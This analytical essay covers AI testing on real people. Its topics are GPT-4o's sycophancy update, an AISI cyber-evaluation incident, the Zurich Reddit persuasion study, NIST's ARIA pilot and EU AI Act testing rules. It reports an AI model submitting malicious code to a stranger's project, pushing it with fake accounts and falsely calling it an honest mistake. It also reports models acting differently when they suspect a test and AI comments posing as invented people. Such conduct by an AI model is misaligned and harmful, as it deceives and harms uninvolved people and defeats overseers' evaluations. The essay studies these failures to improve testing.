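OpenAI is tentative about the cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, as Jain and colleagues later found in their study of students' chat histories. Neither of OpenAI's accounts reports an experiment that removed only the thumbs-up signal, so how much that signal contributed is unknown.

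### What OpenAI changed

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the update, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is a better measure, but some people may stay satisfied for years with a chatbot that always agrees with them.

In its second account, OpenAI went further and promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release even if A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy to its pre-release evaluations, take testers' impressions more seriously, announce even subtle updates, and sometimes let volunteers try a model first.

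OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) describes how the company began to measure sycophancy. In an offline test, models replied to a fixed set of messages that resembled real ones and could provoke flattery. The most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's fast model scored 0.052 (lower is better). OpenAI also kept the live A/B test but changed the oracle, measuring how many of a random sample of the replies that users had received were sycophantic. With GPT-5, that share was 69% lower than with GPT-4o for free users and 75% lower for paying users.

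The offline score had fallen by 64%, so the two measurements roughly agree, which is some evidence that the offline test reflects real use. But OpenAI had also used sycophancy scores to train GPT-5, and the system card does not specify whether the same grader produced the training scores and the test results. If the same grader produced both, GPT-5 may partly have learned to satisfy that grader, much as GPT-4o had learned to satisfy users.

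By July 2026, sycophancy no longer had its own section in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6. The card instead uses forecasts from replayed conversations to cover disallowed content and misaligned behaviour, and simulated users in a mental health benchmark. Some of these tests may well detect flattery, and unlike the A/B test of April 2025, these tests don't depend on the user's approval. However, readers can no longer compare sycophancy scores from one model to the next.

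### When a user's verdict is good enough

Programmers in Copilot Arena vote on a completion before they run the code, so their votes can miss errors that appear only later. It would be reasonable to trust users' judgement when they get feedback quickly, can see the errors and have little to lose. Copilot Arena seems to meet these conditions, since programmers can read a completion, reject it and later run the code, but what they learn from running it comes too late to inform the vote. Suppose a completion removes duplicates from a customer list by comparing names, and the programmer accepts it because it is short and clear. A month later, the programmer finds that it merged two customers called Maria Silva. The programmer can fix the code, but the vote still counts in the model's favour.

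The votes are therefore good evidence of which completion programmers find more convenient, but weaker evidence of which one is correct. Chi and colleagues suggest that future versions could measure how long accepted code stays in the file. That measure would use the later feedback that makes programming a favourable case, although people also delete good code when their plans change.

The GPT-4o update fails the rule more clearly. Someone who invests in a restaurant on ChatGPT's advice may not learn for a year whether the advice was bad, and could lose a lot of money. ChatGPT's users also make many requests that meet the conditions, such as asking for a spreadsheet formula, and a thumbs-up given after trying the formula is useful evidence. An average over all ratings combines ratings from both kinds of request.

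The rule should also require that the user not enjoy the fault. Users' feedback on flattery is immediate, but it is positive. Users did notice the flattery, and their feedback helped OpenAI recognise the problem within days. But a compliment on one plan can look like ordinary kindness, and the fault becomes obvious only when the model praises every plan. Users can describe that pattern in a complaint, whereas a thumbs-up applies to a single reply.

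### The case for experimenting on a few users first

Every release changes what users receive, whether or not the developer calls it an experiment. A company that gives an update to everyone at once exposes all of them to its faults, and without a comparison group it may not be able to tell those faults from ordinary variation. A small randomised trial exposes fewer people and provides a comparison group. This is a good argument for such trials, but it depends on the oracle, the means of judging whether the system's outputs are acceptable.

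Let N be the number of users, h the share whom a faulty update would harm, f the share in the trial, and d the chance that the trial leads the developer to cancel the release. The expected number of people harmed is

hN × [f + (1 − f)(1 − d)]

If a fault harmed one in 100,000 of 500 million users, an immediate full release would harm 5,000 people. If a trial on 1% of users had a 90% chance (d) of stopping the release, the expected number of people harmed would fall to about 545. If the trial measured only approval and users liked the fault, d would be close to zero and the expected number would be close to 5,000 again. OpenAI's small A/B test did not protect the other users, because it made the company more confident about the release.

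A slower rollout also gives people time to notice faults that nobody thought to measure. OpenAI expanded the update from its first users to everyone in about a day, but did not recognise the problem until Sunday. If it had held the rollout at 10% over the weekend, around 50 million weekly users would still have had the update, probably enough for the same complaints to appear, and the other 90% would have kept the old model.

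Even a well-run live trial is hard to justify if the developer could have found the fault without it. OpenAI tested GPT-5 for sycophancy offline with a fixed set of messages, and it could presumably have built a similar test before April 2025, since it had already discussed the risk in GPT-4o. The argument for live trials is stronger for faults that appear only when real people respond, but it doesn't settle whether those people should know they are taking part.

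## A test that reached real people: the UK AI Security Institute incident

A live trial can also affect people who have never used the system. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was measuring how well several models could attack computer networks. During the test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project whose developers had nothing to do with AISI.

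### What was live and what was switched off

The task was a "capture-the-flag" challenge, in which an agent has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI was comparing a new simulated network with an existing one, and did 122 runs across seven models. Mythos 5 accounted for 43 of the runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for 35.

AISI's *Incident Report* identifies two features of the set-up as central to what followed. The agents had open internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous activity, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. Both choices were common in tests of this kind. The agents ran in virtual machines and did not try to break out of them. The virtual machines isolated the agents from AISI's other systems but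 did not protect anyone on the internet.

The test also had a bug that, in some runs, caused the instructions to wrongly tell the agent that the intended route was off limits. As Constantin (2026) explains in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, this made the challenge very difficult, and perhaps impossible, to solve within the rules. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules. But in some runs the agents went beyond the task even though they had everything they needed to solve it properly.

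### The attack and how AISI noticed it

After its permitted attempts failed, Mythos 5 searched GitHub, a public site where programmers share code, for software it thought the target network used. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 picked a project without properly checking that it was connected to the test, submitted malicious code, and used fake accounts to press the maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept, to approve it. When an outside developer warned that the code was malicious, Mythos 5 claimed it was an honest mistake and tried again to add it. The maintainer never approved the code.

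This was the worst case among 19 unsanctioned actions that AISI found in ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs affected real people and organisations.

One agent also left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. The live internet carried effects from one run to the next, much as leaked memory did in Skoll's tests of ACE+TAO. Because the runs were not fully independent, nine in 43 is a shaky estimate of how often a fresh Mythos 5 agent would do this.

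The unsanctioned actions began on July 25. AISI noticed on the morning of July 28, when its general security monitoring detected data leaving through an anonymity network. Within an hour, AISI had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines. Nobody had built monitoring for the evaluation itself. Such monitoring could have detected the actions sooner.

AISI told GitHub about the incident and worked with the company to remove what the agent had left on the site and notify the users it had contacted. AISI also contacted the other people affected. It published its first account on August 4 and arranged for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to review the incident. AISI has also searched about 40,000 transcripts of earlier evaluations for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

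AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. It acknowledges that some actions had limited real effects, and that several attempts failed only because people were vigilant. The finding also seems to rely on a fairly narrow idea of harm. People who had not agreed to be part of the test had to examine malicious code and deal with messages from someone who did not exist. They probably lost some time and some trust in strangers' contributions.

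### Telling the model that its target was real

During the incident, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. AISI (2026) returned to the case in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, and Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report the full results in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The researchers wanted to know whether the model would have stopped if it had understood its target was a real person.

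A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so an agent on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They also added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet was real. Mythos 5 continued from the edited summary with simulated tools and no internet connection. The researchers also asked it direct questions about the same situation.

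With all 16 statements in the summary, Mythos 5 continued the attack in 25 out of 25 samples. Yet when it was asked directly, about four statements were enough for it to usually answer that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. A tester therefore cannot rely on a model's judgement of an action to predict whether the model will take it.

Järviniemi and colleagues then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the agent's notes. This prohibition reduced attacks far more than the facts had, though Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 samples, which is worrying. In ordinary use, such an instruction would usually come from the user or the operator, and might then have more effect.

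Other models showed the same inconsistency. Six of the seven in the main comparison frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. But the result depends somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

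The researchers suspect "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model favoured conclusions that would let it finish the task. They listed 15 clearly invalid arguments that models gave about the maintainer, all favouring the view that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5's most common argument, given in 90% of its answers, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such a file. In 12% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited the date being in 2026, although that was the real year.

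### Why the newer models' results are hard to interpret

Järviniemi and colleagues measured how common this behaviour is by running eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges, with several runs of each. Every challenge began after the agent had failed to solve it by permitted means, so the rates below are weak evidence about ordinary use. The last column gives the main reason found in the models' chains of thought for not going through with an attack.

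| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
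| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 mostly stopped when an attack looked too difficult. A more capable model with the same inclinations might have carried on.

The newer Claude models appear to have improved greatly, but they also suspected much more often that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in its chain of thought in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues found that models generally did not attack when they suspected such a test, so the newer models may have behaved well because they were better at recognising tests.

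Opus 5.5 did not attempt an attack in any of 300 runs, which would normally suggest a true rate below about 1%. But if, for illustration, it suspected a test in 90% of those runs and would never attack when it did, only the other 30 runs would be evidence of how it behaves when it does not suspect one. No attacks in 30 runs is compatible with a rate of nearly 10%.

XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI cannot rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised the test. Both explanations may be right, and these simulations can't show how much each factor contributed.

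In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that its tool results were fabricated, so it may have attacked more freely than it would on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues argue that testers should still take such attacks seriously, since Mythos 5 also described its targets as simulated while attacking a real person. That is a good reason not to dismiss the 32% attack rate, although it might well be lower with real tools.

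### Three ways to connect an agent to the web

In July, AISI gave Mythos 5 access to the real internet, which is one obvious way to make a test more realistic. That access let Mythos 5 reach a stranger. It also added less realism than one might expect, because Mythos 5 treated the real people it found there as simulated.

The safest alternative is a closed copy of the web. Engineers save the pages and software that the agent might need and put them on a network with no outside connection. The agent can act freely there, and the tester can restore the copy and repeat the test. But the copy cannot include people, so a script or another model has to play the maintainer, and it may be easier or harder to fool than the person who refused Mythos 5's code. The copy will also lack anything the engineers didn't think to save, and the agent may realize from the gaps that it is being tested.

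The copy must also be fully cut off from outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained access to strangers' systems during evaluations built by an outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the test environment to the real internet. The mistaken instructions probably made matters worse by giving the model a good reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. One case happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August.

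Read-only access lets the agent consult the real web without changing anything. Agents could still have downloaded tools, which was AISI's reason for allowing internet access. The tester can also see the agent try to open an account or submit code, and count that as a failure, but cannot see what the agent would have done next. In the July incident, some of the worst conduct came after Mythos 5 had submitted the code and people had objected to it.

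Read-only access is also difficult to enforce, because even requesting a page sends data out. A search can reveal private information, and some links cancel a subscription or confirm an order when opened. Limiting the agent to a list of approved sites helps, but it removes much of the variety that made the real web useful.

With the third method, the connection stays live but a person has to approve each outward action, such as sending a message or submitting code. Only this method preserves other people's real reactions, and only to the actions the reviewer approves. It is slow. If each of AISI's 122 runs had produced 50 outward actions, checking them at two minutes each would have taken about 200 hours.

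The reviewer also has to be right nearly every time. A reviewer who stops 95% of harmful actions has about a 64% chance of letting at least one of 20 through (1 − 0.95²⁰), if the mistakes are independent. Persistent agents like Mythos 5 may well make 20 attempts. Reviewers should check the action itself and who would receive it, instead of relying on the agent's explanation. In one of Anthropic's own incidents, an automated monitor would probably have missed the behaviour because the model's reasoning made it look justified.

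A closed copy seems the best default for hacking tests, because the agent needs something it is allowed to attack. Read-only access is better for tasks that mainly require looking things up. Approved live access is easiest to justify when the recipients are colleagues who have agreed to take part, for example by maintaining a private project set up for the test. The agent then deals with real software and with people who can refuse its code, but not with strangers.

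### What AISI changed

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. It was ready to resume most of its evaluations by October 1, when it published *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It had tightened controls on internet access, begun to monitor evaluations as they run, and reassessed how it designs them. Staff must now justify giving agents internet access, which is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests. AISI also said it would add checks that each task is correctly specified and that an agent can solve it by the intended route.

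AISI now holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. The replays support this strongly.

Anthropic also made changes. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes better containment and monitoring, as well as practices for outside organisations that test its models.

### If the agent had held a user's accounts

This was a laboratory test, although the internet connection was live. AISI set the task and ran the agents on its own machines, without protections that the public versions of such models have. The incident therefore can't show how often an agent would behave this way in a customer's environment, where most tasks don't involve breaking into networks. AISI knows of no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

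But if it did happen there, the consequences could be worse. Mythos 5 had to invent people to vouch for its code, but an agent connected to a programmer's email and GitHub accounts could send messages under a name that colleagues already trust. A maintainer who turns down a stranger's code might accept the same code from a regular contributor.

The attack would also be harder to notice. AISI's alarm went off because data was leaving through an anonymity network, whereas an email from a user's own account to a regular correspondent looks like any other. The user might spot it, but only by checking the sent folder.

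Cleaning up would also take longer in a user's own account. GitHub can remove everything posted from a fake account because it is all the agent's work, but in a user's account the agent's messages would be mixed with genuine ones. The user might have to go through weeks of email and tell each recipient which messages to disregard. Until then, the recipients would probably blame the user, and GitHub might suspend the account.

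A mailbox contains more evidence that the people in it are real, such as years of correspondence about holidays and unpaid invoices. That might restrain some models, but the replays give little reason to rely on it with a model like Mythos 5. The user's main advantage over AISI is knowing the recipients. A programmer asked to approve a message to a colleague can often quickly see when it is wrong. But people use agents largely to avoid reading every message, and many would soon approve messages without reading them.

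## Consent and reversal: the Reddit experiment, NIST's field tests and EU law

The maintainer whom Mythos 5 targeted did not know about the test. In software field testing, researchers have usually treated a user's ignorance of a test as a sign of good design. Murphy and colleagues wanted Invite's tests to change nothing the user could see, so that the user "would not even know" about them. The five studies in the survey by Bertolino and colleagues that discuss users' involvement are exceptions. In one, users of a service specify the tests themselves, and in another they run usability tests on request. With some other methods, users might find out only because a test blocks or slows the program.

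Invite's secrecy did little harm, and a user who found out later would have had little to complain about, provided that the test did not touch files or the network. Testing without telling people seems acceptable when it does not affect them and they can find out about it and switch it off. It is much harder to justify when the tester hides something that affects them. Commercial A/B tests fall in between, since they change what people receive, but often no more than an ordinary update would.

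### AI-written comments on r/changemyview

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested, without telling users, whether language models could change people's minds on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The forum provided realistic test conditions, and it also provided an oracle because posters mark the replies that change their view.

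The models posted more than a thousand comments, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. They posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. For some comments, another model first guessed the original poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts, so the reply could appeal to that person.

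iAfrica reports that the researchers also falsely told the models that the users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data, presumably so that the models would not refuse.

In a draft of the findings, the researchers reported that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones. They never published the study, so other researchers can't properly check that comparison. Some of the effect may have come from the life stories the AI invented rather than from better arguments, because people give a survivor's opinion about sexual assault more weight than a chatbot's. The researchers noted that no user had raised concerns about AI-written comments, and suggested that networks of AI accounts could blend into online communities. If so, the danger is real, but it also means that users had no chance to refuse to take part in the experiment.

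The university's ethics committee had reviewed the plan. 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment* reports that the committee called the experiment "exceptionally challenging" and made recommendations that were not legally binding. The committee advised the researchers to justify their approach better, tell participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) reports that they did not follow this advice. Some news reports described the study as approved, which is misleading if readers take it to mean that the committee had endorsed what the researchers actually did.

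The forum's moderators learned of the experiment in March 2025, when the researchers wrote to them. The moderators filed a complaint asking the university to stop publication, discipline the researchers and apologise publicly. Reddit banned the accounts and began making formal legal demands. The researchers decided not to publish, and the principal investigator received a formal warning. The committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand.

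### Whether the question justified the deception

The researchers argued that the subject was so important to society that it was "crucial" to run such a study even if it broke the forum's rules, according to The Week's *Secret AI experiment on Reddit accused of ethical violations*. They also said the benefits outweighed the risks. There is a serious argument for not telling participants, because people who know they are arguing with a machine may be harder to persuade, and someone running a propaganda campaign would not tell them. A test that labelled every AI comment would therefore not measure how persuasive unlabelled ones are.

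The replies mostly concerned the users' right to choose. In The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*, the moderators call the experiment "psychological manipulation". The bioethicist Samia Hurst argues in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that study participants provide a service, so researchers must inform them of even low risks.

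The moderators also pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, as Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) notes. Nobody on Reddit had to read the output. The reply is good but incomplete, because the person who wrote an old post is not there to be persuaded, so somebody else has to judge whether the new argument would have worked.

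The researchers could have recruited people from the forum and told them that some replies over the next month would come from AI, without identifying which until afterwards. The participants would have been more suspicious than usual, making the result less realistic, but they would still have been defending their own opinions. Realism is a reason to delay saying which replies were AI-written, but it does not justify concealing the whole experiment, let alone inventing a sexual assault.

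### NIST's recruited testers

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recruits its testers openly. Its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme combines three kinds of test. Model testing uses fixed prompts, red teaming has people try to make the system break its rules, and field testing has people use it for ordinary tasks. NIST commits in the programme's design document to getting approval from its Research Protections Office before enrolling anyone.

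Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, describe a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications. There were three deliberately harmless tasks, each standing in for a more serious one:

- discussing a television series without giving away the plot, as a substitute for protecting private or dangerous information
- planning meals around someone's diet, as a substitute for risks from personalisation, such as harmful bias
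- planning a trip, as a substitute for situations in which a model confidently states something false

Any US resident aged 18 or over could join the online red-teaming exercise in September and October 2024, and 457 people enrolled, according to Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*. The field test was much smaller. Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, published results for three applications, each on a different task, using ratings from 19 field testers and 51 red teamers as well as experts' annotations of 196 sessions. The scores run from 0 to 10, and a higher score means a greater risk that the application is unreliable or does not do its job:

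| Application | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, travel planning | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| B, television series | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| C, meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

The scores can't show which application is best, because each had a different task and the researchers had not yet worked out how uncertain the scores were. Comparing the three tests of one application is more useful. The meal planner did worst on the fixed prompts, which included requests for hamburgers for someone with coeliac disease and for hamburgers as raw as possible, but did much better with field testers. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that this may be because users missed problems that the annotators noticed, the model is bad at answering isolated prompts, or the prompts don't resemble real use. They also warn that the high scores came from small samples.

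The television task shows how users can miss a problem. The typical field tester strongly disagreed that the application had revealed spoilers, which gave a risk score of 0 for that question. Annotators who read the field-test conversations scored rule-breaking at 3.26. The gap may be partly because the annotators also counted cases where the application withheld harmless information. But someone who hasn't seen a series may not recognise a spoiler until several episodes later.

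The annotators were sometimes unsure too, answering "unable to determine" in 111 of the pilot's 741 initial judgments about whether an application had broken its rules, according to the appendices NIST (2025) published with its report.

In June 2026, the resources page for NIST's *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI* (ARIA) still referred to the pilot, ARIA 0.1. According to the consultancy ML Strategies, the original plan was to run field tests with hundreds or even thousands of people over several sessions. Nothing on the page indicates that these tests have taken place. ARIA does not certify products, so a good score would not amount to official approval.

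### Stakes, time and people who stay away

NIST describes the setting for its field tests as "pseudo-real world conditions". The testers were real people who could choose their own series, meal or destination, but little depended on the answer. The questionnaire asked how likely they were to cook the recommended meal. Someone cooking that evening for a child with a nut allergy would read the recipe differently, and would suffer much more from a mistake.

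With more money, NIST could fix some of this by paying people to use an assistant for six months, long enough for it to build up a memory of them and for them to start trusting it too much. But it could not ethically arrange for a tester to face eviction or have a psychotic episode. The people whose chat histories Moore and colleagues used for *DelusionEval* had been through such crises before researchers contacted them.

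Recruiting more than 19 field testers would probably still not bring in people who distrust the government or are ashamed of what they ask a chatbot.

### The conditions in Articles 60 and 61

Developers who need real stakes have to test on people who are really applying for a job or a loan. The EU AI Act's *Article 60* sets conditions for doing this with high-risk AI systems before their release. These include systems for purposes listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, policing and access to essential services. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, has to meet all of these conditions:

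- It submits a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority, which must approve it. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law does not allow that.
- It registers the test under an EU-wide identification number. Tests for policing, migration and border control go in a non-public part of the database.
- The test lasts no longer than necessary and at most six months. The provider can extend it by another six if it first notifies the authority and explains why.
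- The people taking part give informed consent. The only exception is for law enforcement, when asking for consent would make the test impossible. The test must then have no negative effect on them, and the provider must delete their personal data afterwards.
- People who are vulnerable because of their age or a disability receive appropriate protection.
- Qualified people oversee the test.
- It must be possible to effectively reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions.

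Participants can withdraw at any time without giving a reason or being put at a disadvantage, and can have their personal data deleted. The provider must report serious incidents and is liable for damage under ordinary liability laws.

Before people consent to a test, Article 61 requires the provider to explain its purpose, any inconvenience it may cause, how long it will last, the right to refuse or withdraw, and how to ask for the system's output to be reversed or disregarded. Participants also receive the test's identification number, the provider's contact details and a copy of their dated consent.

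These rules would not cover most of the tests in earlier sections. A general chatbot or an email assistant is usually not a high-risk system under the Act, and a program that argues on Reddit probably isn't one either. But the conditions are still a useful standard for judging such tests, and the lack of consent would have been enough for the Zurich experiment to fail it.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

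In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, keeps the conditions in Article 60 but extends them to AI in products such as medical devices and toys. It does not change Article 61.

A new Article 60a lets member states allow real-world tests of AI in other products, including cars, aircraft and machinery. It keeps most of Article 60's conditions, including consent, but not the requirement that the AI's outputs be reversible. The omission is understandable, because a physical action such as a car's swerve can't be undone, but it removes this protection from some of the tests where a mistake could do the most permanent harm. National rules must still ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights.

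The wider testing rules have applied since August 2, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*. But the Omnibus postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems until December 2, 2027, for Annex III uses and until August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products.

Until December 2027, a company can apparently release a hiring assistant without meeting the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems, but a company that tests one on real applicants before release has to meet every condition in Article 60. In most cases, the postponed requirements will not apply to systems already on the market by then unless their design changes significantly. Data protection law applies in the meantime, but a company in a hurry might find it easier to release the assistant than to test it under Article 60 first.

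### Testing a hiring assistant on real applicants

Suppose a French company has developed an assistant that recommends which job applications to reject. An employer with 1,000 applicants for accounting jobs agrees to try it. The company gets its plan approved, registers the test, signs an agreement with the employer about who is responsible for what, and asks the applicants for consent.

Applicants may worry that refusing will count against them. Their consent is free only if refusing doesn't affect their chance of getting the job, which is easiest to ensure if the recruiter doesn't know who refused. The employer also needs another way to process applications from people who refuse or who withdraw halfway through.

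Say 600 of 1,000 applicants agree to the test, and the assistant wrongly recommends rejecting 5% of them. If it would have made the same mistake with 15% of the other 400, perhaps because more of them have gaps in their work history, the true rate for all applicants is 9%. The company can't correct its estimate by testing the assistant on people who have refused. It could use invented applications with similar gaps, but that would be a laboratory test.

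Whether an employer can reverse a rejection depends mainly on timing. If the assistant recommends rejecting 400 of the 600, a recruiter who spends five minutes on each application can check them all in about 33 hours. The recruiter can then correct any mistakes if nobody has received a rejection letter and the jobs are still open. Once other people have signed contracts, the employer can apologise and reconsider the application, but it can't give the applicant the same chance again.

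A safer design is a silent trial, in which the recruiter decides without seeing the assistant's recommendations, so the employer has nothing to reverse. The company would probably still need the applicants' consent, because Article 60 has no general exception for minimal risk like the one that can apply to silent medical trials in the United States. The company would also be comparing the assistant's recommendations with the decisions of a recruiter who may be prejudiced against the same people.

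### Secrets and beliefs

The disclosure of a secret is harder to reverse than a rejection. If an assistant tells a manager that an employee is looking for another job, the manager will still know even if the company deletes the message and the employee's data from the test.

It is less clear whether a changed belief can be reversed. The Zurich researchers could tell people that the sexual assault survivor did not exist, and some would reconsider. Others might have forgotten where they got the opinion or still find the argument convincing. Many people also read forums without posting, so a correction sent to everyone who had replied would not reach them.

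The wording of Article 60 fits these cases badly. The Act's definition of an AI system lists four kinds of output: predictions, content, recommendations and decisions. The condition about reversal omits content. A court might still apply it to an email or comment that recommends something, but the condition is better suited to a system that scores applications than to one that writes to people.

### Consenting for the people in an inbox

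Suppose a man agrees to let a company test an email agent on his inbox, which includes a message from his sister about a pregnancy she has mentioned to nobody else. He can accept the risks to himself, but his sister has not agreed to anything. It isn't clear that she counts as a subject of the test, since the Act defines a subject as someone who "participates". The amended Act confirms that EU law on personal data and the confidentiality of communications still applies, so his consent does not remove her protection under those laws.

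Asking everyone who has written to a user for consent is rarely practical, and some of them will probably refuse. The company could remove the messages of those who refuse, but the agent might then pass only because an email that would have made it fail is missing. The request would also tell all of them that the user is letting a company test software on his mail.

How much his sister's consent matters should depend on what the test does with her message. If the agent runs on his own device, cannot send anything and reports only a pass or a failure with enough noise added, the test exposes her information little more than an ordinary spam filter does. If he donates the inbox to researchers, strangers may read about the pregnancy, so the researchers should ask her first or remove her messages. If the agent can write to her, she is taking part in the test even if she doesn't know it, and only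 she can consent to that.
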